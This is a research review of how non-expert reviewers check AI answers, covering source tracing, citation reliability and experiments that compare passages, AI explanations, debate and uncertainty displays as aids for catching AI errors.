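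In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how badly such errors affect detection software. They counted an error as self-consistent if a model gave the same wrong answer in its standard response and in 15 further samples. They then tested how well semantic entropy separated right answers from wrong ones when four models answered trivia and science questions. On the scale that Steyvers and colleagues used, where guessing scores 0.5, semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on errors that varied, but only between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent ones.

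The low scores follow largely from the definition, since self-consistent errors have almost no entropy. Right answers sometimes vary, so these errors can look more certain than right answers. More importantly, larger models in the Qwen and Llama families made far fewer errors that varied, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. These models are well behind those of late 2026, so their error rates are out of date, but the pattern suggests that asking again may become less useful as models improve. In the example above, suppose a better model answered only 4 questions at random and still repeated its error on 10. A single answer would be wrong 12% of the time, and an answer that never changed would still be wrong about 10% of the time.

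Asking a different model is a better check. On questions where one Qwen model consistently made the same error, a larger Llama model consistently made that error only 9.6% of the time. Other pairs of models may share more mistakes, especially popular misconceptions. Raters who aren't allowed to use AI in their work would need the project to supply the second answer.

### Conflict with what the reviewer knows

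An answer that conflicts with a fact the reviewer knows well is probably wrong, and noticing the conflict takes no extra time. But a false belief feels the same as knowledge. When Theta gave neither an explanation nor sources, participants in the experiment by Kim and colleagues had little to rely on except their own beliefs. They rejected 32.8% of the right answers and only 21.8% of the wrong ones. Only about 40% of the answers they rejected were wrong.

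Kim and colleagues deliberately chose questions that most people get wrong, so reviewers would presumably do better on ordinary questions. But the result shows that how well the check works depends on the subject as well as the reviewer, because a correct answer may sound wrong when it is surprising or contradicts a popular misconception.

Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and abandon a correct answer. Nearly everyone did this in the experiment by Lee and colleagues when the passages agreed on the wrong answer, though many may only have guessed right at first. Before reading the model's answer, a reviewer could write down their own and how they know it. If the two differ, a remembered source or direct experience would be a reason to look up the disputed fact, while a hunch would be a much weaker reason.

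## Does tracing a claim to its source make non-experts more accurate?

A false answer can be internally consistent, so a reviewer sometimes has to check it against outside information. Source tracing means opening the source that an answer cites for a claim, or looking for independent sources. Both take longer than reading the answer and depend on whether the reviewer can tell a good source from a bad one.

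### How fact-checkers judge a website

Much of the research on this skill is about websites and predates chatbots. Wineburg and McGrew (2017), education researchers at Stanford, watched 45 people evaluate live websites: ten historians with doctorates, ten professional fact-checkers and 25 Stanford undergraduates. In one task, participants compared the websites of the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for children's doctors in the United States, and the American College of Pediatricians, a small group that had split from it over adoption by same-sex couples. Both sites look official. All ten fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but only five of the ten historians and five of the 25 students did.

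The historians and students mostly stayed on the page and read it closely. According to an article in the education magazine Kappan, they often trusted official-looking logos and domain names, which any organisation can acquire. The fact-checkers read laterally, which means they soon left the page and looked up the organisation behind it on other sites, using new browser tabs. They returned to read the original page more closely only after doing this.

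Accounts differ on how long this took. According to Kappan, the fact-checkers learned more, often in a fraction of the time. Digital Promise, an education non-profit, says they took longer to reach a conclusion because they spent more time sorting through search results before opening one, a habit known as click restraint. In both accounts, the fact-checkers spent little time on the unfamiliar page and more on choosing what to read next.

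Reading laterally, or leaving a page to check other sources, did not help everyone. Some historians and students tried it, but Stanford News (2017) reports that they often searched poorly, for example by not putting quotation marks around an exact phrase. The fact-checkers had years of practice, so their results don't show how much a novice would gain from the method.

### A routine that beginners can learn

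Mike Caulfield, who works on digital literacy, turned these habits into a routine called SIFT in 2019. It has four steps:

1. Stop before reading further or sharing, and ask whether the source is familiar.
2. Investigate the source by looking up who is behind it.
3. Find better coverage of the same claim from a source with a good reputation.
4. Trace claims, quotations and images back to their original context.

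Readers don't always need every step. Someone who cares only whether a claim is true can skip the unfamiliar site and go to step 3. For an AI answer, step 2 applies to the sites it cites, since a chatbot's reputation is weak evidence that any single sentence is true. Step 4 often matters most, because the model may have misread a good source.

Lessons in lateral reading seem to change what students do. Wineburg, Breakstone and colleagues (2021), in *Lateral Reading on the Open Internet*, trained high-school teachers in an urban district, who then gave six one-hour lessons over three months. The 271 students in those classes improved significantly more at judging the credibility of online content than the 228 students in ordinary classes.

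*Lateral reading* (Breakstone, Smith and colleagues, 2021) tested an online course that 87 college students took at their own pace. Hardly any of the students left the page to check a source before the course, but most did so at least once afterwards. The study had no control group, so some of the change could come from taking a similar test twice. Both studies tested students on websites soon after the teaching ended, and neither tested whether students could judge AI answers under a time limit.

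### When searching makes people believe false news

Telling people to search, without teaching them how, can make them less accurate. *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which people judged recent news articles that professional fact-checkers had also judged. In the first experiment, people encouraged to search online were about 19% more likely to believe a false or misleading article than people who judged it without searching. Searching also increased belief in false news in the other four experiments.

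The researchers used a browser extension to record what people found. The increase in belief was concentrated among people whose searches returned low-quality sites. Aslett and colleagues attribute this to data voids, topics on which few reliable sources have published anything. When a false story is new, the sites that repeat it may be almost the only ones that use its wording. Someone who pastes its headline into a search engine therefore tends to find more copies of the story, which can look like independent confirmation.

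Fact-checkers are less likely to make this mistake because they consider who published each result before they trust it. The participants in these experiments were encouraged to search but were not trained to do this. Their results do not contradict the classroom studies, but they are a reason not to tell people only to "look it up".

A reviewer who pastes a sentence from an AI answer into a search engine runs a similar risk. Searching for the fact in neutral terms would be safer. For example, to check whether more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, a reviewer could look up the populations of Brazil and South America. This advice follows from the mechanism, but the experiments did not test it on AI answers.

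### What happens when an AI answer comes with sources?

The experiment by Kim and colleagues also varied whether Theta, the fictional AI system, gave links to sources. With half of the answers wrong, the four kinds of response gave these results:

| Theta's response | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
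| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

Adding sources to a bare answer reduced agreement with wrong answers by ten points and raised agreement with right ones by six. Accepting every answer would have made participants 50% accurate, and they did better than that only when the responses included sources.

Whether to show an explanation alongside the sources depends on how often the AI is wrong. People rejected more wrong answers when they saw only the sources, and accepted more right answers when they also saw an explanation. Based on the figures in the table, sources alone give higher accuracy only when more than about 43% of answers are wrong. Most AI systems in use are wrong less often than that, though a reviewer who mainly needs to catch errors might still prefer to see no explanation.

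Most participants never opened a source. Of the 308 people, 189 opened none, and 45 opened at least one for all four of the answers that had them. Those 45 people account for more than half of the cases in which anyone looked. The next table shows how often participants answered correctly, depending on whether they opened a source:

| | When Theta was right | When Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Opened a source | 81.7% | 37.0% |
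| Had sources but opened none | 74.8% | 24.2% |
| Had no sources | 72.7% | 19.5% |

People who opened a source rejected 37% of wrong answers and 18% of right ones, so they were about twice as likely to reject a wrong answer as a right one. People who left the links closed rejected 24% of wrong answers and 25% of right ones, so their rejections gave almost no indication of whether an answer was wrong.

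People who opened a source spent 2.11 minutes on a question, compared with 1.08 minutes for those who did not. If 20% of answers were wrong, these detection and false rejection rates would make them about eight percentage points more accurate than people who did not open one. That would be worth the extra minute, but they would still be less accurate than someone who accepted every answer, partly because most people get these questions wrong.

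The comparison does not prove that opening a source caused the higher accuracy, because people chose whether to open one. Those who did may have been more careful in general, or may have looked when they already had doubts. The first table is better evidence of cause because the researchers randomly assigned which answers had sources. Across answers with and without explanations, offering sources raised accuracy on wrong answers from 19.5% to about 27%. The gap between people who opened a source and those who did not accounts for only about three points of that rise. Some people may have learned something from the web addresses alone, or become more careful because the links were there.

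Even people who opened a source accepted 63% of the wrong answers, although the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate. They may have skimmed the page, missed the relevant passage or opened the least helpful of the three links. In Kim and colleagues' earlier sessions with ChatGPT users, people who checked a source when ChatGPT was wrong reached the right answer seven times and accepted the wrong one four times. In one of the seven cases, the person read a source and found that ChatGPT had assumed the wrong size for the board in the game Go.

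Sources also gave people unwarranted confidence. When the AI gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' average confidence in their own final answer from 4.92 to 5.43 out of 7, but only 32% of those final answers were right.

### Citations as a sign of quality

If most people don't open the links, a citation affects them mainly by its presence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 people each asked a chatbot ten questions and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw search results relevant to the answer as citations, and others saw citations picked at random from earlier participants' questions.

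People trusted answers with citations more, even when the citations were random, although relevant ones raised trust further. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants checked citations on only 193 of 1,976 answers (9.8%), even though hovering over the citation number to see the web address counted as a check. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. A glance at the address may be enough to remove the extra trust that random citations create, though people who were already suspicious were probably more likely to look.

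A citation that looks plausible may be harder to discount. Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, showed a representative sample of 4,927 US adults AI-written answers to search questions, such as how often adults need vaccines. References raised trust by about as much when they were invented or broken as when they were valid. The increase was larger among people without a college degree. It also varied a lot by topic and was statistically clear for only three of the nine.

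Both experiments measured trust rather than accuracy. A person who trusts a true answer with a broken link is right, but for a poor reason. They could also trust a wrong answer with the same kind of link, because the two look alike.

Votes that compare AI answers show a similar pattern. *Search Arena* (2025) analysed votes on pairs of answers from AI systems that search the web, using a version of the formula that adjusts rankings for style. Voters rewarded irrelevant citations (weight 0.27) about as much as citations that supported the claim (0.29). Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect, though careful voters would have penalised them. A reward model trained on such votes would reward an irrelevant citation nearly as much as a supporting one.

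Researchers rating answers in their own field are less easily impressed by the number of citations. In *SciArena* (2025), a platform on which researchers compare answers to scientific questions, voters clearly preferred citations that were relevant and attached to the right claim. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) later analysed 12,249 of these comparisons by 102 researchers, who had access to the sources. After adjustment for the length and content of the answers, an answer with one standard deviation more citations than its rival was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win, while one that drew more evenly on a wider range of sources was 1.8 points more likely.

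In a second, much smaller set of 169 comparisons, people with doctoral-level training also penalised answers whose numbered citations did not match the reference list. Readers can spot such mismatches quickly without knowing the subject.

These raters differed from ordinary voters in training, motivation and the kind of question they judged, so it is unclear which difference made them more discerning. Access to sources was probably not enough by itself, since participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment had it too. AI raters do not clearly solve the problem either. Hou and colleagues gave the same pairs to four AI models that could not open the sources, and all four favoured a wide range of citations more strongly than the researchers had.

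### How often do AI citations support the claim?

Reviewers can't safely rely on AI citations without opening the links. In *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references*, Kevin Wu and colleagues (2025) found that the sources given by GPT-4o with web search failed to support about 30% of its individual statements, and nearly half of its answers contained at least one unsupported statement. Models without web search did worse.

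For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC had journalists in 18 countries assess more than 3,000 answers about the news from four popular chatbots. The journalists found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of the answers. In *Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*, Sohn, Hong and Park cite an estimate that about a quarter of ChatGPT's citations do not support its answer.

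These rates come from different subjects and definitions of failure, and the models are at least a year old, so current models may cite more accurately. But the rates are high enough that a project should measure its own model's rate before letting reviewers accept citations without checking them.

A claim can be true even if its cited source doesn't support it, since a model can state a true fact and cite the wrong page. The usefulness of checking a source therefore depends on how often sources support right answers and how often they support wrong ones. Suppose 20% of answers are wrong, and the cited source supports 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones. An answer then has about a 6% chance of being wrong if its source supports it, and about a 65% chance if it doesn't. If every answer has a citation, seeing one without opening it leaves the chance at 20%.

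In this example, the sources that support wrong answers could themselves be wrong. A reviewer who only opens the link cannot detect those cases, because the page and the answer agree. The reviewer would have to read laterally, checking what others say about the page or the claim.

Some failures take only seconds to find. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 US case, the court sanctioned lawyers who had submitted judicial decisions invented by an AI system. Searching for each decision by name would have shown that something was wrong. A missing source is a strong reason to doubt an answer. Confirming that a source exists adds only a little support, because the reviewer still has to find the passage and compare it with the claim.

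### How often can users check, and how often do they?

In everyday conversations, chatbot answers often include no link to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, drew on two large collections of chatbot conversations from 2023 to 2025 to study 368,644 answers that made a checkable claim or recommendation and got a reply engaging with it. About 31.9% of these answers appealed to research, experts or some other authority, but only 1.33% contained a web address.

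The gap is probably smaller than these figures suggest. The software that detected appeals to authority was right in only about two-thirds of the cases a person reviewed, and correcting for that would lower the ratio from 24:1 to about 16:1. The saved conversations may also leave out sources that users saw. For Perplexity, a search-based chatbot, they had no source for 39.8% of the answers that seemed to cite one.

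Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers in their next message. Biswas and Lin counted corrections as well as messages such as "What is your source?" or "Are you sure?" They could not see whether anyone clicked a link or searched elsewhere, so the true rate of source tracing could be higher or lower. Their figure also measures something different from the 9.8% who checked citations in the experiment by Ding and colleagues.

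Asking the chatbot for confirmation is also a weaker check than opening a source, because the reply comes from the system that made the claim. It counts as source tracing only if the chatbot supplies a source and the user reads it. How often users questioned answers also varied between conversations. Among conversations with at least five relevant exchanges, users in the most sceptical tenth questioned or disputed more than 70% of the answers.

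Users were slightly more likely to question or dispute answers that appealed to authority than other answers, after the researchers adjusted for topic, model and answer length. This doesn't contradict the experiments in which citations raised trust, because people may ask more questions about claims that matter to them, and chatbots may mention research more often when making those claims.

Starting an answer with an expression of uncertainty might lead more people to check its source. In the pilot study by Sohn and colleagues, participants checked the source 70% of the time when the answer began with words such as "I'm not sure" and 30% of the time when it did not. The study had only six participants, so these figures only justify running a larger one.

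### Questions that a web search does not settle

Source tracing works best when the answer is a fact that someone has published in plain words. The raters in the Google DeepMind study got about a quarter of their judgments wrong even though they could search the web. Specialist questions can be much harder, because the reviewer has to understand the sources and reason from them.

Rein and colleagues (2023) measured this difficulty in *GPQA*, a set of multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Specialists wrote the questions and earned bonuses for ones that other specialists could answer but outsiders could not. The outsiders had, or were working towards, doctorates in other fields. They could use the web but not AI assistants, and typically spent more than 30 minutes on each question.

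The non-experts got 34% of the questions right, compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. Someone who knew the answers to 12% of the questions and guessed the rest would score the same. Specialists in the subject got 65% right, or 74% excluding mistakes they recognised afterwards.

The writers set out to defeat web searches, so the result applies to difficult questions, not to specialist work in general. Raters also have a somewhat different task, because they judge a proposed answer instead of finding their own. But the outsiders were better educated than most raters and had at least six times as long as a rater with a five-minute limit. A rater without specialist training can still check that a cited chemistry paper exists and that a number in the answer matches the one in the paper. If the answer depends on reasoning that no source spells out, more searching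 is unlikely to help, and the rater needs a specialist.

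## What should a reviewer in a hurry be shown?

Opening a source takes time, and most people in the experiment by Kim and colleagues never opened one. Software can find relevant passages in advance and show them next to the answer, either alone or with an added explanation, verdict or confidence score. These additions leave the reviewer less to work out but make the reviewer more dependent on the software being right.

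### Passages or an explanation?

*Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) is an early comparison of what to show people who are checking claims. In the study, 80 crowdworkers each judged 20 claims as true or false, with no time limit. Half the claims were false, and all came from a collection of claims that people wrote using Wikipedia and intended to fool others. One group saw only the claims. Another also saw ten passages from Wikipedia, and a third saw a short paragraph in which ChatGPT gave a verdict and its reasons, based on the same ten passages. ChatGPT's verdict was right for 78% of the claims.

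People shown passages were right 73% of the time and took 2.53 minutes per claim, while those shown explanations were right 74% of the time and took 1.01 minutes. The one-point difference in accuracy could easily be chance, but both groups did significantly better than people who saw only the claims, who were right 59% of the time. Judging by these averages, a reviewer in a hurry should be shown the explanation.

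The averages combine cases where ChatGPT was right with cases where it was wrong. When it was wrong, people who read its explanation judged the claim correctly only 35% of the time, compared with 54% for people shown passages for the same claims and 49% for people shown neither. Explanation readers spent about as long on wrong explanations as on right ones. Many wrote that the explanation looked convincing, or that they trusted it because they knew nothing about the topic.

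When people did overrule a wrong explanation, the most common reason (41%) was that it contradicted itself. For example, ChatGPT labeled as false the claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York, but its explanation placed his death in Massachusetts and his burial in New York City.

People shown both the passages and the explanation took 2.7 minutes and were not significantly more accurate than those shown the passages alone. All these forms of help also relied on the ten passages the search returned, which contained all the necessary evidence for 81.5% of the claims. When some of the evidence was missing, ChatGPT's accuracy fell from about 80% to 68%, and people were less accurate too, whichever form of help they had.

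### Speed and accuracy in newer tests

Each group in that experiment had only 16 people, and the model was GPT-3.5. Researchers have since tested other forms of help with newer models. Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), at the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared a full document with three passages from it and with an AI explanation. *HoT* (Nguyen, Bolton and colleagues, 2025) added coloured highlights to a model's reasoning. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) showed people a model's reasoning or arguments about its answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) displayed the model's uncertainty. Jain and colleagues' fact-checking study at Google DeepMind tested nine forms of help, and three of its results appear here.

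| Study | What reviewers saw | Seconds per judgment | Reviewer right when AI was right | Reviewer right when AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Si and colleagues | Claim only | – | 61% | 49% |
| | Ten passages | 152 | 79% | 54% |
| | AI explanation | 61 | 87% | 35% |
| | Passages and explanation | 162 | 87% | 43% |
| | Explanations for and against | – | 73% | 56% |
| Irons and colleagues | Full document | 46 | 91%* | 74%* |
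| | Three passages | 33 | 84%* | 81%* |
| | AI explanation | 25 | 98%* | 40%* |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Plain reasoning | 62 | 79% | 72% |
| | Highlighted reasoning | 47 | 84% | 55% |
| Palod and colleagues | Answer only | – | 60% | 46% |
| | Full reasoning | – | 75% | 46% |
| | Summary of reasoning | – | 66% | 49% |
| | Argument for the answer | – | 74% | 42% |
| | Arguments for and against | – | 68% | 53% |
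| Villavicencio and colleagues | No uncertainty display | – | 82% | 53% |
| | One score for the answer | – | 77% | 44% |
| | A score for each reasoning step | – | 82% | 49% |
| | Uncertain words coloured | – | 88% | 42% |
| Jain and colleagues | No help | – | 71% | 62% |
| | Search results and quotations | – | 79% | 64% |
| | Quotations, reasoning and verdict | – | 86% | 45%* |

Figures with an asterisk are estimates calculated from other results in the same study. Rows are comparable only within a study, because the questions and reviewers differed between studies. The last two columns separate the cases the AI judged correctly from those it got wrong, even where reviewers did not see its verdict.

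The kinds of help that raised accuracy most when the AI was right usually led to the lowest accuracy when it was wrong. Such help mainly makes people accept more of the AI's answers, whether correct or not. Retrieved passages and quotations are the main exception, since people who had them did at least as well as people with no help in both cases.

### Three passages instead of a whole document

Irons and colleagues tested people on a common office task, checking facts that an AI has extracted from a document. Each of the 162 participants checked 15 answers, such as where a study took place or what it found, taken from three articles about threatened animals. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. The researchers had the AI write the wrong answers, then edited them to match the right ones in format and detail so that participants couldn't identify them by style.

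Counting only correct judgments, people worked significantly faster with passages than with the full document, and faster still with explanations. Overall accuracy was 85.7% with the document, 83.1% with passages and 80.8% with explanations, and these differences were not statistically significant (p = 0.08). On wrong answers alone, however, people with explanations did significantly worse than either of the other groups (p < 0.001). This is the main risk of explanations, the fastest method, and a project that looked only at overall accuracy would have missed it.

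The test was somewhat unfavorable to explanations. Participants read that a different AI would check each answer and explain whether it was correct, but the researchers had told that AI to justify the answer. It sometimes argued against a wrong answer anyway. An AI told to look for errors might have helped people catch more of them.

Passages had a drawback too, since people who saw them accepted only 64.7% of the answers although 70% were right. They may have rejected answers that three passages were not enough to confirm. In an exploratory analysis, the type of help made no clear difference to accuracy on short answers such as a location. On lists or summaries, people were significantly more accurate with the full document than with explanations. They were also more accurate with the full document than with passages, but that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08).

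The better choice also depends on how often the AI's answers are wrong. If the estimated rates in the table held elsewhere, explanations would give higher overall accuracy whenever fewer than about 26% of answers were wrong. If 10% were wrong, a reviewer would be right 92% of the time with explanations and 84% with passages. But about 6% of the answers accepted with explanations would be wrong, compared with 2.5% of those accepted with passages. Passages therefore suit work where a missed error would do serious harm and someone can recheck rejected answers.

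### Making the AI's reasoning easier to follow

A designer can try to make the AI's own reasoning easier to check instead of adding outside evidence. Nguyen and colleagues tested a method in which a model repeats the question with tags around the key facts, then writes its reasoning with matching tags wherever it uses those facts. Software turns the tags into colours, so a reader can see at a glance which fact each step relies on.

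In one study, 63 students each judged ten answers to arithmetic and reading questions, with at most two minutes per answer. Half the answers in the pool were wrong. Students saw the reasoning either with or without highlights. Highlights made them about 25% faster and slightly better at recognising right answers, but the share of wrong answers they caught fell from 72% to 55%.

The students' accuracy varied widely, with standard deviations of 20 to 30 percentage points. If the two groups were about equal in size, the 17-point fall in detection is about 2.6 standard errors and the six-point gain on right answers is about 0.9, so the loss is probably real but the gain could easily be chance. A highlight makes it easy to see where a number came from, but the reader still has to work out whether the model used it correctly.

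Nguyen and colleagues estimate that highlights would still raise overall accuracy on realistic questions, because models are usually right. By their figures, highlights help if the AI is right more than about 75% of the time. With 10% of answers wrong, students would be right about 82% of the time with highlights and 78% without, while someone who accepted every answer would be right 90% of the time.

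Models that reason before answering produce a long text called a reasoning trace, and many AI products show users a summary of it. Palod and colleagues tested whether these texts help people who cannot solve the problem themselves. They gave 125 high-school graduates eight problems each in mathematics, physics and chemistry from India's engineering entrance exams. Half of the AI's answers were wrong, and each misjudgment reduced the participant's bonus by 25 cents.

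People who saw the full trace accepted 75% of the right answers, compared with 60% for people who saw only the answer. Both groups accepted 54% of the wrong ones. Each group made about 100 judgments of right answers and 100 of wrong ones, so the standard error of a difference between two groups is roughly seven points. The 15-point gain on right answers may be real, but it is less certain because the same people made repeated judgments. The differences on wrong answers were at most 11 points between any two groups and could all be due to chance.

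Participants also reported whether the text had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. When they found the text helpful, they judged the answer to be correct 87% of the time, but only 56% of their judgments were accurate. When they found it unhelpful, they judged the answer to be correct 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgments were accurate. The text they most often called helpful was the one-sided argument, which a different model had written after the answer. A project that asks reviewers which form of help they like, and chooses on that basis, could easily choose the most persuasive one.

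Reviewers who can check an answer themselves may gain nothing from an explanation. In *Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026), 19 students judged answers to competition mathematics problems. They were right 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the model's justification. The difference is about four judgments out of 152, so the experiment shows neither a benefit nor any clear harm.

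For larger tests, Zhu and colleagues used AI models as raters. They divided answers into right and wrong ones, and divided each group again by whether the rater had judged them correctly without the justification. The score was the average accuracy over the four groups, so a rater who accepted everything would get 50%. Rewriting justifications in simpler or more structured language did not raise the score consistently. Two kinds of rewriting that added new information did, by about two to nine percentage points. For mathematics, a model compared the solution with several others and pointed out disagreements. For factual questions, a stronger model checked each claim, and the rewritten text marked the ones it had flagged. Nobody has shown that human reviewers would benefit as much, but the results suggest that extra checking is worth more than clearer presentation. (Another approach is to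 train models to write solutions that are easier to check.)

### Arguments for and against

A reviewer who sees the case for both sides has no single verdict to copy. Si and colleagues had ChatGPT argue both that each claim was true and that it was false. When ChatGPT's ordinary explanation was wrong, people were right 56% of the time with both arguments and 35% with the explanation alone (p = 0.009). When the ordinary explanation was right, they were right 73% of the time with both arguments and 87% with the explanation alone (p = 0.008). People shown both arguments did not do significantly better in either case than people who read passages.

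Participants mostly sided with the more convincing argument, but sometimes neither argument was obviously weaker. For example, one false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third of all time in wins. The argument against it listed him as fifth, and the argument for it only repeated that he was third. Readers who did not already know his rank could not tell which was right. In other cases, both texts supported the same verdict because ChatGPT had failed to argue the wrong side, and people sensibly took this as a sign that the verdict was correct.

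In a study by Palod and colleagues, people who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted wrong answers least often, 47% of the time. The researchers conclude that only this form of help improved judgments of both right and wrong answers, but their figures show that a summary of the reasoning also improved both, by smaller amounts. With 25 people in each group, all of these improvements could be due to chance.

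In AI safety research, debate is a proposal for supervising models that know more than their judges. Two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person decides. The evidence so far is discouraging for reviewers with little time. Jain and colleagues cite two 2022 studies by Parrish and colleagues in which neither one nor two rounds of debate helped people answer hard questions about a text. They add that debate has worked mainly when the AI has information the judge lacks.

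Their own test of debate showed raters two complete fact-checks of the same sentence, one concluding that it was accurate and the other that it was not. Raters were right 64.9% of the time, compared with 67.3% without help, but the difference was not significant. The debates gave raters twice as much text to read as the next longest form of help, and they may have ignored much of it. The AI also had not been trained to argue both sides, so better debates might help more.

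### Displaying the AI's uncertainty

Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing people a model's uncertainty improves their decisions. They recruited 192 graduates who did not work in medicine and gave each one eight medical questions with AI answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links and search the web. Some saw one uncertainty score for the whole answer, some saw a score for each step of the reasoning, and some saw the answer with its uncertain words coloured red. The rest saw no uncertainty display.

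Average accuracy was between 62% and 66% in every group, and neither accuracy nor time differed significantly between groups. But the displays did change people's behaviour. People who saw coloured words agreed with the AI 73% of the time, significantly more than the 67% for people without a display. Those who saw a score for each step searched the web for 25% of questions, compared with 34% with no display, perhaps because they felt that some of the checking was already done.

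The model was often confident when it was wrong, so its scores could not have helped people much. The three displays also used different methods to estimate uncertainty, so it is hard to know whether the amount of detail caused the differences. Steyvers and colleagues found that statements of certainty help people when the stated certainty matches how likely the model is to be right. A project should therefore test its scores against known answers before showing them to anyone. If the scores are good, it can also use them to choose which outputs a person needs to see.

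### Sending only the doubtful sentences to people

Jain and colleagues used confidence in this way. On the 1,918 sentences from Google's chatbot, their AI rater was more accurate than a majority vote of human raters (87.7% compared with 80.6%), so letting people overrule it everywhere would have made the ratings worse. The researchers therefore looked for the sentences on which people were better. The system works as follows:

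1. The AI fact-checks the sentence 50 times, each time picking out quotations from the web and reasoning from them to a verdict.
2. Software discards any run with formatting errors, which leaves about 33 on average.
3. The most common verdict becomes the AI's rating. The share of runs that agree with it becomes the AI's confidence, which lies between 50% and 100% because there are only two verdicts.
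4. If the confidence is above 62%, the AI's rating stands. Otherwise, several people rate the sentence and their majority vote decides.

For example, if 20 of 33 runs rate a sentence "accurate" and 13 rate it "inaccurate", the confidence is 61% and the sentence goes to people for review. If the split is 21 to 12, the confidence is 64% and the AI's rating stands.

This rule sent 280 sentences to people, about 15% of the set. People were significantly more accurate than the AI on these sentences (71.3% compared with 60.5%, p = 0.006). Using people's answers for these sentences and the AI's for the rest raised accuracy on the whole set from 87.7% to 89.3% (p = 0.012), or about 30 more sentences right.

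The rule misses errors that the AI repeats in most runs. The AI misjudged about 236 sentences, but only about 111 of these were among the 280 that went to people. Even perfect raters could not have corrected the other 125, so the combined accuracy could not have exceeded about 93.5%. The researchers also chose the 62% threshold and measured the result on the same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it would on new ones. Other thresholds below 74% also beat the AI alone, so the gain does not depend on choosing exactly 62%.

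### Nine forms of help for doubtful sentences

Jain and colleagues then asked whether the AI could still help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided raters into ten separate groups of about 72 people each. One group had no help, and each of the others saw a different part of the AI's fact-check. The quotations always came with the search results. Compared with no help, raters' accuracy changed as follows:

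| What raters saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations and reasoning | Better | No clear change |
| Quotations, reasoning and confidence | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
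| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | Better | Worse |
| Quotations, reasoning, verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Debate between two opposing fact-checks | No clear change | No clear change |

"No clear change" means the difference was not statistically significant. Four groups saw either reasoning without a verdict or a verdict with or without confidence. Accuracy on the AI's mistakes was lower in all four than with no help, but the drop was significant only in the group that saw both verdict and confidence.

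Search results with selected quotations were the only kind of help that significantly raised accuracy across all 280 sentences, from 67.3% to 73.3% (p = 0.023). This is evidence-only help, meaning reviewers see passages or quotations without an AI's verdict or argument. The quotations were copied word for word from web pages, so they could be useful even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them. Search results alone made little difference (68.7%) and took raters the longest to read, so the AI probably helped most by picking out the few sentences that mattered.

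The p-value calls for some caution because the study compared nine forms of help with no help. If none had worked, the chance that at least one would reach 0.023 by luck could have been as high as about 19%. In a further test, raters could double their pay by being accurate. Those with quotations were right 72.4% of the time and those without help 68.9%, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.348). The two other studies that tested passages also found that people caught more errors with them than with explanations, which strengthens the case for quotations.

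Every form of help in this study, including quotations, made raters slower. In a follow-up with quotations, they took about four minutes per sentence. People in the CSIRO study needed only 33 seconds with passages, because the passages replaced a whole document. Passages seem to save time when they reduce how much the reviewer has to read, but slow the reviewer down when they add to it. A rater with a five-minute limit would need very few quotations, already matched to the claim.

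In the follow-up, which produced the study's best result, the researchers collected more ratings per sentence so that they could use a majority vote. Single raters with quotations were right on 75.1% of the 280 doubtful sentences, while the majority vote was right on 84.5%, or about 237. The AI was right on about 1,513 of the other 1,638. That makes about 1,750 of the 1,918 sentences, and the researchers report a combined accuracy of 91.3%, significantly better than the 89.3% they got with unaided raters (p = 0.001).

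However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the quotations. The follow-up was open to everyone who had taken part before, so its raters had more practice than the unaided raters in the first experiment.

### Help can stop working as reviewers improve

A later round of experiments suggests that practice explains much of the gain. Jain and colleagues drew on the same pool of raters, who by then had more experience of fact-checking. They tested a new group without help alongside groups with three forms of help. Individual raters without help were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first experiment. On the doubtful sentences, they were right 74.1% of the time, up from 67.3% in the earlier test of the nine forms of help.

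Quotations no longer gave a significant benefit. Combining the AI with a majority vote of unaided raters was 90.3% accurate, and adding quotations raised this only to 90.5%. Showing raters everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the doubtful sentences to 70.0%, significantly below the 74.1% of unaided raters (p = 0.004), and lowered the combined accuracy to 88.9%.

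The researchers did not follow the same people from beginner to expert. Raters who kept coming back may have been more able or more interested from the start, so practice may not explain all of the improvement. Either way, a form of help that worked for one group of raters did not work for a more skilled group, and sending doubtful sentences to people was still useful.

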